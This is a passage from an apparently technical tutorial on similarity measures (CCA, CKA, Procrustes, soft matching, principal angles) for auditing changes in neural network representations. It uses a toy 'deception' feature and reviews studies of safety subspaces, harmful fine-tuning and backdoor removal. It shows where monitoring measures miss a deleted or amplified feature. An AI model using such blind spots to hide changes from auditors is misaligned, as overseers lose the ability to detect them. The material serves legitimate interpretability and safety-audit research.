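| Topic 2, honest | (−10, −1) | (1, −10) | (−10, 0) | (−10, −5) |

Let X be the original matrix and Y the changed one. Every column already has mean zero. The squared entries of the topic column sum to 400 and those of the deception column to 4, so topic accounts for 99% of the variance.

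Change (a) rotates the residual stream, which is harmless if the later layers have rotated to match. A coordinate-by-coordinate comparison still makes it look like the most drastic change, because each input's new vector is at right angles to its old one and the raw cosine similarity is 0. Change (b) destroys all the information about deception, and change (c) makes deception much more prominent. An auditor comparing two separately trained models would want a measure that ignores (a) and detects (b) and (c).

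The formulas below use two measures of the size of a matrix M. The squared Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries. The nuclear norm ‖M‖_* is the sum of the singular values, which give M's size along each of its principal directions. The singular values of X are 20 and 2, the square roots of 400 and 4.

### Linear regression

The simplest method predicts one representation from the other. To predict X from Y, the auditor finds the matrix B that minimises the squared error and reports the share of the variance that the prediction explains:

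R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖_F² / ‖X‖_F²

Any invertible linear transformation of the predictor Y leaves this score unchanged, because B can compensate for it. For the target X, only rotations, reflections and overall rescaling leave the score unchanged, and each direction of X is weighted in proportion to its variance.

Changes (a) and (c) score 1 whichever representation is the target. For (b), the original activations predict the changed ones perfectly, so regression in that direction misses the deletion. Predicting the original activations from the changed ones explains 400/404 of the variance, or 0.99, which few auditors would find alarming. Running the regression both ways at least shows which model has lost information.

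Regression is also unreliable for wide layers. If Y has as many independent coordinates as there are inputs, a regression on Y can fit X perfectly whatever X contains. The auditor then has to penalise large weights or score the fit on held-out inputs.

### CCA and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis treats the two representations alike. It looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one of the representations has no directions left. The resulting correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the canonical correlations. (They are also the cosines of the principal angles between the two column spaces.) The usual computation takes three steps:

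1. Subtract the column means from X and Y.
2. Replace the columns of each matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same space. Call the results Q_X and Q_Y.
3. Compute the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X, which are the canonical correlations.

To get a single score, the auditor can average their squares:

mean squared CCA = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖_F² / k = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …) / k

CCA's invariance comes from step 2. An invertible linear map changes the columns of a matrix but not the space they span, so Q_X spans the same space before and after. Step 2 also discards all information about size, so the topic column and the deception column both end up with length 1, and CCA gives them equal weight.

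Changes (a) and (c) therefore score 1. Change (b) leaves one canonical correlation of 1 and one of 0, so its score depends on the divisor k. Kornblith and colleagues divide by the width of the narrower representation. If the auditor drops the empty column, that width is 1 and the deletion also scores 1. Dividing by the larger rank gives 0.5. The eigenspace overlap score, included in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, does this and is the better choice for an auditor looking for lost features.

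Even so, the 0.5 overstates CCA's sensitivity, because deception is one of only two directions here. In a layer with 4,096 independent directions, losing one would lower the score only to 4,095/4,096, or 0.9998.

CCA gives noise the same weight as signal, and two variants are designed to prevent this. SVCCA runs a principal component analysis on each representation, keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance, and applies CCA to those. In the example, topic alone explains 99.01% of the variance in X, so SVCCA discards the deception coordinate before the comparison and the deletion scores 1. The amplification also scores 1 if the auditor divides by the smaller number of retained components. SVCCA isn't invariant to every invertible linear map, because stretching a direction can change which components are kept.

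Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but weights each canonical correlation by how strongly that direction overlaps with the columns of X:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

Here xⱼ is column j of X, and hᵢ is X's i-th canonical combination, scaled to length 1. In the example, the weights are 20 for topic and 2 for deception. The deletion scores 20/22, or 0.91, if the lost direction counts as a correlation of zero, and the amplification scores 1. PWCCA is awkward for the residual stream because its weights add up absolute overlaps with individual columns, so rotating X can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the overlaps and the correlations turns the formula into the R² of linear regression, which stays the same when X is rotated.

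### Why CCA seemed too permissive

The first section mentioned a proof that measures like CCA cannot tell wide representations apart when there are few inputs, and the three steps above show why. After centring, a representation of four inputs has at most three linearly independent columns. Any two representations with three such columns span the same space, so all their canonical correlations equal 1 even if the models have nothing in common.

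Kornblith and colleagues' second objection would hold even with more data. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance, so stretching a layer's activations changes what the next layer learns from them. Rotating the activations has no such effect, at least in a linear network. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common operation in image networks, applies an invertible linear transformation that changes a network's behaviour. CCA also gives two networks that agree only in their highest-variance directions the same score as two that agree only in their lowest-variance directions.

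To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts. Each layer in one copy should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA scored between 1.4% and 15.1%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

This result matters less for language models. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, all the measures did reasonably well, and mean squared CCA was slightly ahead of linear CKA. But CCA missed differences in scale between attention and feed-forward sublayers. So the better reasons for an auditor to be wary of CCA are that it needs many inputs and ignores how prominent a feature is.

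### Comparing tables of inputs

Instead of matching coordinates, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and CKA compare tables of how the inputs relate to one another.

In RSA, the auditor chooses how to compare two inputs and how to compare the resulting tables, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that these choices determine the invariances. Euclidean distances between inputs don't change under rotations, reflections or constant offsets. The original version of RSA instead correlated the activity patterns of two inputs across coordinates, and rotating the axes can change that correlation. It then compared the tables by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the entries, so it misses any change that preserves that order.

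The six pairs of inputs in the example have three distinct Euclidean distances: 2 for inputs that differ only in honesty, 20 for those that differ only in topic, and 20.1 for those that differ in both. Amplification changes these to 10, 20 and 22.4. The order is the same, so the Spearman correlation with the original distances is 1. Deletion changes them to 0, 20 and 20, and the new ties lower the correlation to 0.87. But that drop depends entirely on the gap between 20 and 20.1, and a little noise could also have changed the order of those distances. The Pearson correlation between the original distances and those after deletion stays above 0.9999.

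Linear CKA uses inner products:

1. Subtract the column means from X and Y.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, the two tables of inner products between inputs.
3. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine between the lists.

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖_F ‖L‖_F) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The second form gives the same number and takes less computation when there are fewer coordinates than inputs. A rotation Q cancels at step 2 because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, and the cosine removes any overall scale. Other invertible linear maps generally change the tables, and therefore the CKA value.

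CKA depends heavily on variance. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote CCA and CKA in terms of the principal directions of each representation. In this form, mean squared CCA adds up the squared overlaps between one representation's directions and the other's, while CKA first multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of the two directions.

The example shows what this does. The original variances, without dividing by the number of inputs, are 400 and 4. Deletion changes them to 400 and 0, and amplification to 400 and 100:

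- Deletion: CKA = (400 × 400) / (√(400² + 4²) × 400) ≈ 0.99995
- Amplification: CKA = (400 × 400 + 4 × 100) / (√(400² + 4²) × √(400² + 100²)) ≈ 0.973

The deception feature accounts for about 1% of the variance, but CKA uses products of variances, so the feature's weight relative to topic is only one ten-thousandth. A model could lose the feature completely and CKA would stay the same to about four decimal places, so a high CKA can't show that a low-variance feature has survived. The CCA score fell when the feature was deleted but remained perfect when it was amplified, so a high CCA can't show that the feature is as prominent as before.

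Real networks may agree in only a few directions. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two image networks shared were mainly the high-variance ones. In the second-to-last layer, the networks shared about ten directions, which was also the number of classes they had learned to distinguish. A high CKA there might mean little more than that both networks separated the classes.

CKA can also be low for harmless reasons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that linear CKA is sensitive to duplicated features as well as to unequal scaling. If a model stored the deception coordinate in 25 identical columns instead of one, its CKA with the original would be 0.973, the same as if it had multiplied the coordinate by five. The paper also proves that two networks can represent the same function with the same essential features without having a CKA near 1.

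Auditors who report a CKA score should state which version they used. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, compared the code from five research projects and needed 12 names to distinguish the CKA variants. The variants differ in the kernel (the function that compares two inputs), in the estimator, which affects how much a small sample biases the score, and in whether the code converts the result to an angle. Some variants gave very different scores for the same pair of datasets.

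### Procrustes distance

As a formula, the Procrustes distance is:

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖X − YQ‖_F, where Q is any orthogonal matrix

The best Q has an exact formula, so the auditor doesn't have to search for it:

1. Subtract the column means from X and Y.
2. Compute XᵀY and its singular value decomposition USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values.
3. Set Q = VUᵀ.

The distance then follows from the sizes of the matrices:

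d² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

This last formula also works when the two models have different widths, and gives the same answer as padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. Rotations, reflections and constant offsets do not affect the distance, but overall scale does. To ignore scale as well, the auditor can use the Procrustes angle:

θ = arccos( ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F) )

The rotation in (a) gives an angle of 0. The deletion gives arccos(400 / (√404 × √400)), about 5.7 degrees, and the amplification gives arccos(420 / (√404 × √500)), about 20.9 degrees. The unscaled distances are 0, 2 and 8. The last two equal the changes in the length of the deception column, which deletion reduced from 2 to 0 and amplification increased from 2 to 10.

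Procrustes detects both harmful changes, though it is still more sensitive to high-variance features. Deleting a feature that accounts for a share s of the total variance gives an angle whose sine is √s. For a feature with one ten-thousandth of the variance, the angle is 0.57 degrees, which may be smaller than the difference between two measurements on different samples of prompts.

### How CKA and Procrustes are related

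Procrustes and CKA start from the same information, although Procrustes fits a rotation and CKA compares the tables K and L without fitting anything. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) proved in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that the Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between K and L. Physicists use the Bures distance to compare quantum states. The Procrustes angle is 0 exactly when CKA is 1.

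They part ways in how they weight that information. When two representations share their principal directions, as in changes (b) and (c), CKA is the cosine between their lists of variances. For the amplification these are (400, 4) and (400, 100). The cosine of the Procrustes angle is the same calculation with singular values, (20, 2) and (20, 10). Variances are squared singular values, so CKA exaggerates whatever is already large. Converting CKA to an angle makes the comparison direct:

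| Change | Angle from CKA | Procrustes angle |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Rotation | 0° | 0° |
| (b) Deletion | 0.6° | 5.7° |
| (c) Amplification | 13.5° | 20.9° |

The gap between Procrustes and CKA can be very large when a model spreads information over many weak directions. Suppose the layer has the topic coordinate and 400 uncorrelated coordinates, each as weak as the deception coordinate. (This needs more than four inputs, but 450 prompts would be enough.) The weak coordinates account for 80% of the variance. Deleting all of them gives a Procrustes angle of 63 degrees, but CKA is still 0.98.

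Harvey, Larsen and Williams derived general limits on the disagreement. If r and r′ are the ranks of the two representations, then

CKA / √(r r′) ≤ cos² θ ≤ min(r, r′) × CKA

With 450 prompts, the ranks can be as high as 449. A CKA of 0.99 would then guarantee only that the Procrustes angle is at most about 87 degrees, which is almost no guarantee. In simulations with random matrices of much lower rank, CKA and the cosine of the Procrustes angle could still differ by a factor of two or three. *Contravariance Theory* shows that a high CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity once the overall scale is fitted, but CKA may have to be extremely close to 1 for this to hold, as the 400 weak coordinates show.

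Procrustes is the safer default for an auditor who wants to ignore rotations and cares about weak features. CKA is still useful for matching layers or recognising related models, where the dominant structure matters most.

### Distances that add up

One minus CKA and one minus the average canonical correlation are not true distances, because they can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose the angle between a base model and its first checkpoint, defined as the arccosine of their similarity, is 10 degrees, the angle between the first and second checkpoints is also 10 degrees, and the angle between the base model and the second checkpoint is 20 degrees. One minus the cosine is 0.015 for each step and 0.060 overall, so the overall value is twice the sum of the two steps. Using the angles themselves as distances removes the problem.

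Williams and colleagues expected violations of the triangle inequality to be most common in large collections of similar networks, where the similarity scores are close to 1. A family of fine-tuned models is one such collection. The researchers tested one minus the cosine of the Procrustes angle on two datasets. In recordings from 48 mouse brain regions, 17 of 1,128 pairs had at least one violation. In the first layer of a large set of image networks, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs did. Taking the arccosine of the similarity score removed these violations, and the same conversion turns CKA into a true distance. The correction also affected later analysis, because grouping the brain regions with the corrected and uncorrected measures produced trees that were only about 85% similar.

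An auditor with many models may also want to plot them as points on a map. Williams and colleagues found that about 20 dimensions were enough to reproduce the distances between models well, with errors of at most 5% to 10% for 95% of pairs in larger maps. Two dimensions, the usual choice for a plot, distorted the distances badly.

The Procrustes distance is one of the shape metrics, which minimise the distance between two representations over a group of distance-preserving transformations. Shape metrics satisfy the triangle inequality. To align Y with X, we can first align Y with a third representation Z, then apply the transformation that aligns Z with X. Because the transformations preserve distances, this leaves Y no further from X than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. The combined transformation belongs to the group, so the best direct alignment of Y with X is at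 least as close.

The last step fails for invertible linear maps in general, because they can stretch distances. Minimising over them directly gives linear regression, whose result depends on which representation is the target. Williams and colleagues avoid this by first whitening the data, which means rescaling it to have equal variance in every direction. Whitening removes the effect of any invertible linear map except for a rotation, which the Procrustes angle ignores. The result is the arccosine of the average canonical correlation.

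### Partial whitening

An auditor can also stop part of the way. For a centred matrix X and a number α between 0 and 1, partial whitening computes

X_α = X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2))

and then takes the Procrustes angle between X_α and Y_α. The formula replaces every singular value σ with ασ + (1 − α). At α = 1 nothing changes, and the measure is the ordinary Procrustes angle. At α = 0 every singular value becomes 1, and the measure is CCA in the form of an angle. In between, weak directions count for more than in Procrustes and less than in CCA.

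The table gives the angles for the example, with each representation scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1 and the deleted direction left at zero.

| α | (b) Deletion | (c) Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7° | 20.9° |
| 0.9 | 10.8° | 18.3° |
| 0.5 | 28.9° | 8.5° |
| 0 | 45.0° | 0° |

Lowering α makes the measure more sensitive to the loss of a weak feature and less sensitive to its amplification. Even slight whitening (α = 0.9) nearly doubles the angle for the deletion and only slightly reduces the angle for the amplification. Whitening also gives more weight to noise in weak directions, so the auditor needs more inputs for a stable result.

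Scaling first is important because α mixes σ, which depends on the size of the activations, with 1, which does not. On the unscaled activations, α = 0.5 gives 19.5 degrees for the amplification instead of 8.5. As Klabunde and colleagues note, the measure ignores overall scale only at α = 0 and α = 1. Williams and colleagues describe a second version, which uses ((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)^(−1/2) and gives different results between those two values. An audit report should state α, the formula and the scaling.

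### Matching single neurons

All the measures described so far, apart from PWCCA and some forms of RSA, ignore rotations, which is too permissive for feed-forward neurons. For two layers of equal width, the strictest shape metric uses the one-to-one pairing of neurons that minimizes the distance between the layers. Standard algorithms can find this pairing without trying every one.

Layers of different widths have no one-to-one pairing. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, solve this by letting a neuron divide its match among several partners. If the layers have d and d′ neurons, each neuron in the first has a weight of 1/d to give away, and each in the second must receive exactly 1/d′. The method chooses the division P that makes the total squared distance between matched neurons as small as possible:

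distance² = min_P Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

This distance satisfies the triangle inequality. If the auditor first centres each neuron's activations and scales them to length 1, the same P maximises the weighted average correlation, Σ Pᵢⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ), which is easier to interpret than the distance.

Requiring every neuron to have a partner prevents the common mistake of judging a network more similar to others just because it is wider. A simpler method matches each neuron in X to the neuron in Y that correlates with it best, which can leave some of Y's neurons unmatched. Khosla and Williams give an example of two networks that score 0 against each other under this method, but each score a perfect 1 against a third, wider network.

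On the four inputs, the soft matching correlation for the deletion is 0.5, because half the weight has to go from the lost neuron to one that doesn't correlate with it. For the amplification, the correlation is 1 because it ignores the size of each neuron's response, but the soft matching distance does reflect the change.

The rotation in (a) swaps the two neurons and flips the sign of one, which gives a correlation score of 0. Using absolute correlations, as the previous section recommended for gated layers, raises the score to 1. A 45-degree rotation mixes the neurons and gives a score of about 0.55 even with absolute correlations. An auditor who applied soft matching to the residual stream would therefore raise a false alarm over a harmless rotation.

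Khosla and Williams found that individual neurons' responses matched across networks more closely than chance would predict, both in deep layers of artificial networks and in brain recordings. Measures that ignore rotations cannot detect this agreement.

### Finding the right measure

*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) argues that most of these measures compare the wrong kind of geometry. Its example is a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled into a spiral. Distances along the surface are identical, but CKA and Procrustes use distances straight through the surrounding space, and the result is a large difference. The paper's alternative compares how two networks stretch small changes in the input. It distinguished networks that had learned new features from networks that had barely changed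 their initial ones, while the common measures rated the two groups as highly similar. The method assumes that inputs vary smoothly, as images do, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to a list of text prompts.

In most audits, the auditor chooses among the measures in the table below. All of them except the raw comparison also ignore constant offsets if the auditor subtracts the column means. The table's last column refers to changes (b) and (c).

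| Differences to ignore | Measure | What counts most | Harmful changes missed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the coordinates correspond | Raw difference or cosine | Coordinates with large values | None, but the cosine can hide small changes |
| Order of neurons | One-to-one or soft matching distance | Neurons with large responses | None |
| Order of neurons and the scale of each one | Soft matching correlation | All neurons equally | Amplification |
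| Rotations and reflections | Procrustes distance | High-variance directions | None |
| Rotations, reflections and overall scale | Procrustes angle | High-variance directions | None |
| Rotations, reflections and overall scale | Linear CKA | High-variance directions, much more strongly | Deletion |
| Rotations, reflections and anything that keeps distances in the same order | RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation | The order of the distances | Amplification |
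| Rotations and reflections, with adjustable sensitivity to stretching | Partial whitening, 0 < α < 1 | Depends on α | None at α = 0.5 or 0.9 |
| Invertible linear maps of the predictor only | Linear regression | High-variance directions of the target | Amplification, and deletion if the original is the predictor |
| Invertible linear maps that leave the same top components | SVCCA | The retained components equally | Both |
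| All invertible linear maps | Mean squared CCA, divided by the larger rank | All directions equally | Amplification |

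## Comparing subspaces with principal angles and Grassmannian distances

The measures in the previous section compare whole sets of activations, but sometimes an auditor cares about only a few directions, such as the ten along which a layer's activations vary most, or those in which fine-tuning changed a weight matrix. All the combinations of these directions form a subspace, so one direction gives a line and two give a plane. Principal angles measure the tilt between two subspaces.

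### From bases to distances

To compute principal angles, an auditor takes three steps:

1. For each subspace, choose perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it. Write them as the columns of two matrices, A and B.
2. Compute the singular values of AᵀB.
3. Take the arccosine of each singular value.

The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The choice of basis doesn't affect the angles, because rotating the columns of A within their subspace leaves the singular values unchanged.

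The set of all k-dimensional subspaces is called the Grassmannian, and Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, list the common distances on it. Three of them are:

- Geodesic distance: √(θ₁² + … + θ_k²), the length of the shortest path between the two subspaces
- Chordal distance: √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_k)
- Largest angle: θ_k

Many papers instead report the overlap, the average of the squared cosines of the principal angles. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it equals 1 − d²/k, where d is the chordal distance and k is the dimension of each subspace.

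Suppose a layer has four coordinate axes, and the original subspace is the plane spanned by the first two axes. The table compares it with four other planes.

| Directions that span the new plane | Principal angles | Geodesic | Chordal | Largest angle | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) | 0°, 0° | 0° | 0 | 0° | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87, 0) | 0°, 60° | 60° | 0.87 | 60° | 0.63 |
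| (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0°, 90° | 90° | 1.00 | 90° | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.87, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.87) | 60°, 60° | 85° | 1.22 | 60° | 0.25 |

The first new plane is the original one with a different basis, so every distance is zero. The measures rank the last two planes differently. Replacing one direction completely is the larger change by geodesic distance and largest angle, but tilting both directions by 60 degrees is the larger change by chordal distance and overlap.

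Ye and Lim show that any distance between two subspaces that stays the same when both rotate together must be a function of the principal angles. If an auditor reports all the angles, readers can therefore compute any such distance. A summary of the angles can hide a large change in a few directions. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) uses the mean angle to compare weights during reinforcement learning. If training replaces one direction in a 100-dimensional subspace with a direction orthogonal to the whole original subspace, the mean angle is only 0.9 degrees.

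### Directions across coordinates and across inputs

An activation matrix X with n rows and d columns defines two kinds of subspace, which are easy to confuse because the same code computes principal angles for both.

The rows of X are points in activation space, so their main directions are vectors with d coordinates. Comparing these directions between two models makes sense only if the coordinates correspond. Rotating one model's residual stream rotates its subspace but not the other model's. The comparison therefore suits a model and its fine-tuned version, but not two models trained from scratch. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) depends on this correspondence. It computes a safety subspace once from a guard model, which screens text for harmful content, and keeps that subspace fixed while fine-tuning the model.

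Comparing subspaces of activation space can reveal changes that comparing single neurons does not. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared separately fine-tuned bilingual models. The models used largely the same neurons, but their main activation directions diverged in the upper layers.

However, principal angles do not depend on how much variance lies along each direction within a subspace. In the four-input example from the previous section, the topic and deception coordinates span a plane, and multiplying the deception coordinate by five leaves that plane unchanged. Both principal angles are 0, so the comparison does not detect the amplification. If the auditor keeps only the top direction, which is topic, the angle is 0 even when deception is deleted, but it is 90 degrees after the harmless 90-degree rotation.

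Each column of X contains one number for each of the n inputs, so the columns span a subspace of ℝⁿ. Two models' subspaces can be compared there even if their activations share no coordinates. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares them using canonical correlations, which are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The comparison is invariant to any invertible linear transformation of either model's activations, because such a transformation leaves the subspace unchanged.

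In either space, two subspaces must share at least one direction if their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space. With 450 prompts and centred columns, the space of inputs has 449 dimensions. Two column subspaces of dimension 300 then share a subspace of at least 151 dimensions, even if the models have nothing in common.

Auditors can also compare changes in weights. Subtracting the original weight matrix from the fine-tuned one gives an update, whose singular vectors describe its main directions. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares such updates using principal angles. It treats an angle near 0 degrees as a shared direction and an angle near 90 degrees as a direction nearly absent from the other update. Comparing weight updates also requires shared coordinates.

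### How many directions to keep

A common rule is to keep the smallest number of directions that explains a chosen share of the variance. Wang, Cottrell and Wei (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Grassmann Manifold Representations for Spatial Transcriptomics Alignment*, use such a rule to compare gene activity across tissue samples. They note that keeping too few directions can leave out meaningful variation, while keeping too many brings in weak, unstable ones. Leaving out meaningful variation is a serious danger in a safety audit. A 99% threshold, like the one in SVCCA, would discard the deception coordinate in the four-input example. It is safer to repeat the comparison over a range of dimensions and check whether the conclusion changes.

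A variance threshold often gives the two models subspaces of different dimensions. Ye and Lim extend the geodesic distance to this case by using one principal angle for each dimension of the smaller subspace. The result is zero whenever one subspace lies inside the other. If fine-tuning removes one of ten directions and leaves the other nine unchanged, all nine angles are 0, so the distance is 0 despite the loss. This extension also violates the triangle inequality.

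Ye and Lim's alternative counts every missing direction as an angle of 90 degrees, which restores the triangle inequality and gives a distance of 90 degrees for the lost direction. But if the fine-tuned model keeps all ten directions and needs four more to reach the variance threshold, the distance is 180 degrees, which is a false alarm. Using the same number of directions for both models avoids this problem.

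The cutoff also affects stability. Suppose the variances along a layer's three main directions are 10, 1.01 and 1.00, and the auditor keeps two. If the last two variances each change by 0.01, they can swap places. The third direction then replaces the second, and one principal angle becomes 90 degrees even though the activations have barely changed.

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a bound that describes when this can happen. For the top k directions,

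chordal distance ≤ 2√k × ‖C − C′‖ / gap

Here C and C′ are the two covariance matrices, ‖C − C′‖ is the largest change in variance along any direction, and the gap is the difference between the smallest variance kept in C and the largest one discarded. In the example, keeping one direction gives a gap of 8.99, so the angle can be at most 0.13 degrees. Keeping two gives a gap of 0.01 and an upper bound of 2.8 on the chordal distance, which is useless because the chordal distance between two planes can't exceed 1.41.

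Directions inside the subspace can have similar variances without making it unstable, because mixing them leaves the subspace unchanged. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the same noise moved the subspace further when the gap was small, and dividing the noise by the gap made the results for different gaps look similar.

### Overlap by chance

Even random subspaces overlap. In a space with d coordinates, a random k-dimensional subspace captures, on average, k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, so the expected overlap between two such subspaces is also k/d. With 4,096 coordinates, the expected overlap is about 0.002 for 10 directions, 0.25 for 1,024, and 0.5 for 2,048.

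*Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) derives the distribution of the angles between two random subspaces of a large d-dimensional space. If both subspaces have dimension αd, where α is at most one half, the angles range from about arccos(2√(α(1 − α))) to 90 degrees. For 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the smallest angle is about 84 degrees. For 1,024-dimensional subspaces it is about 30 degrees, which could easily be mistaken for a meaningful similarity. For 2,048-dimensional subspaces, the angles spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees.

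*GCPO* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning in language models, corrects for chance by subtracting the overlap expected from an update with no preferred direction. This correction is necessary but not sufficient, because activations in real models concentrate in a few directions. The subspaces for two unrelated sets of prompts will therefore usually overlap more than random subspaces do.

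### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

The distribution of random angles matters for a study of how two kinds of fine-tuning change a model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good ones. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, applied the two in that order to Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using a game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test of whether the skill carried over. Llama's accuracy on this test peaked at 17.5% early in supervised fine-tuning, fell to 9.0% by the end, and recovered to 15.4% after reinforcement learning.

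The singular values of the attention matrices barely changed in either stage. The principal angles between the weights before and after training started at about 25 to 30 degrees and rose to 90 degrees, and the curves for the two methods were almost identical. Jin and colleagues concluded that both methods mainly rotate the singular vectors, in virtually the same way, preserving the leading vectors while changing the rest.

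The angles do not support that conclusion. Principal angles are sorted from smallest to largest, so the curve always rises, and the first angle does not correspond to the first singular vector. Two methods can also produce equal angles while moving the weights in different directions, just as two towns can both be 100 kilometres from London but far from each other.

Another problem is that Jin and colleagues kept all the singular vectors. On the shorter side of a matrix, these vectors span the entire space, so every angle must be 0. On the longer side, the angles look like those expected by chance. The feed-forward matrix they plotted measures 14,336 by 4,096 in the Llama model, and Aubrun's formula gives a range of about 25 to 90 degrees for two unrelated subspaces of that size. For the key and value matrices, which measure 1,024 by 4,096, the range is 30 to 90 degrees. Fine-tuning normally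 changes weights only slightly, so it would be surprising if the new subspace kept no similarity to the original. An error in the calculation seems more likely than a real rotation of this size.

Jin and colleagues also replaced the singular vectors of the reinforcement-trained models with those from supervised fine-tuning. This lowered Llama's accuracy on the changed rules from 16.2% to 10.6%, but Qwen's only from 19.8% to 19.0%. Because the singular values of the two versions were nearly the same, the swap nearly restored the supervised model. The result confirms that the important differences were in the vectors, but it does not depend on the principal angles or show what the vectors do.

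The later paper *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between rotation and forgetting more cautiously, as a correlation. It also reports the pattern of loss and recovery outside the card game. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on a safety benchmark fell from 74.5 to 70.1 after supervised training on reasoning problems, then rose to 72.9 after reinforcement learning.

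### The search for a safety subspace

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety training changes a model along a few identifiable directions. If it does, a developer could protect those directions or remove the part of an update that interferes with them. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested this assumption on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen-2.5.

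They obtained two candidate safety subspaces for each model. One came from the alignment update, the difference between the developer's base model and its aligned version. The other came from a narrower safety update, which they made by fine-tuning the base model on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled safe and unsafe responses. Starting from the aligned and safety-tuned models, they then ran three kinds of further training:

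- Useful: 20,000 mathematics problems
- Harmful: 4,000 unsafe BeaverTails examples
- Contaminated: a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples

The measure of usefulness was accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To measure harmfulness, GPT-4o-mini rated the models' responses to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

The first experiment kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace. The share kept grew in proportion to the subspace's dimension and was about the same for useful and harmful updates. Random subspaces of the same dimension kept about as much. But the part in the top alignment directions affected behaviour more than an equally large part in random directions, making useful updates more useful and harmful updates more harmful.

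The second experiment removed the candidate directions from the contaminated update. Before any removal, this update raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5 7B from 0.74 to 0.81 and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96. Removing more directions lowered both. Removing the top alignment directions lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, so it was a poor filter.

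In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates directly. For each update, they kept enough singular vectors to account for a chosen share of its squared singular values, then computed

overlap = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖_F² / min(k_V, k_W)

where Q_V and Q_W hold the k_V and k_W vectors kept. This is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. The value expected by chance is the larger of the two dimensions divided by d. Because the formula divides by the smaller dimension, a subspace inside a larger one scores a perfect 1.

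All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should both have used it, since they change safety in opposite directions. Instead, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most, though in the safety-tuned models the useful and safety updates did. Individual layers and a model made safe with a different training method gave consistent results.

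The last experiment compared activations on three sets of 5,000 prompts: mathematics prompts, harmful prompts from BeaverTails, and harmful prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. For the aligned model and its useful and contaminated versions, Ponkshe and colleagues recorded the activation at the last generated token and averaged the overlap over layers 65% to 90% of the way through each model. All the sets overlapped more than expected by chance, but the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that safety is entangled with general learning and "not linearly separable".

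### What the negative result rules out

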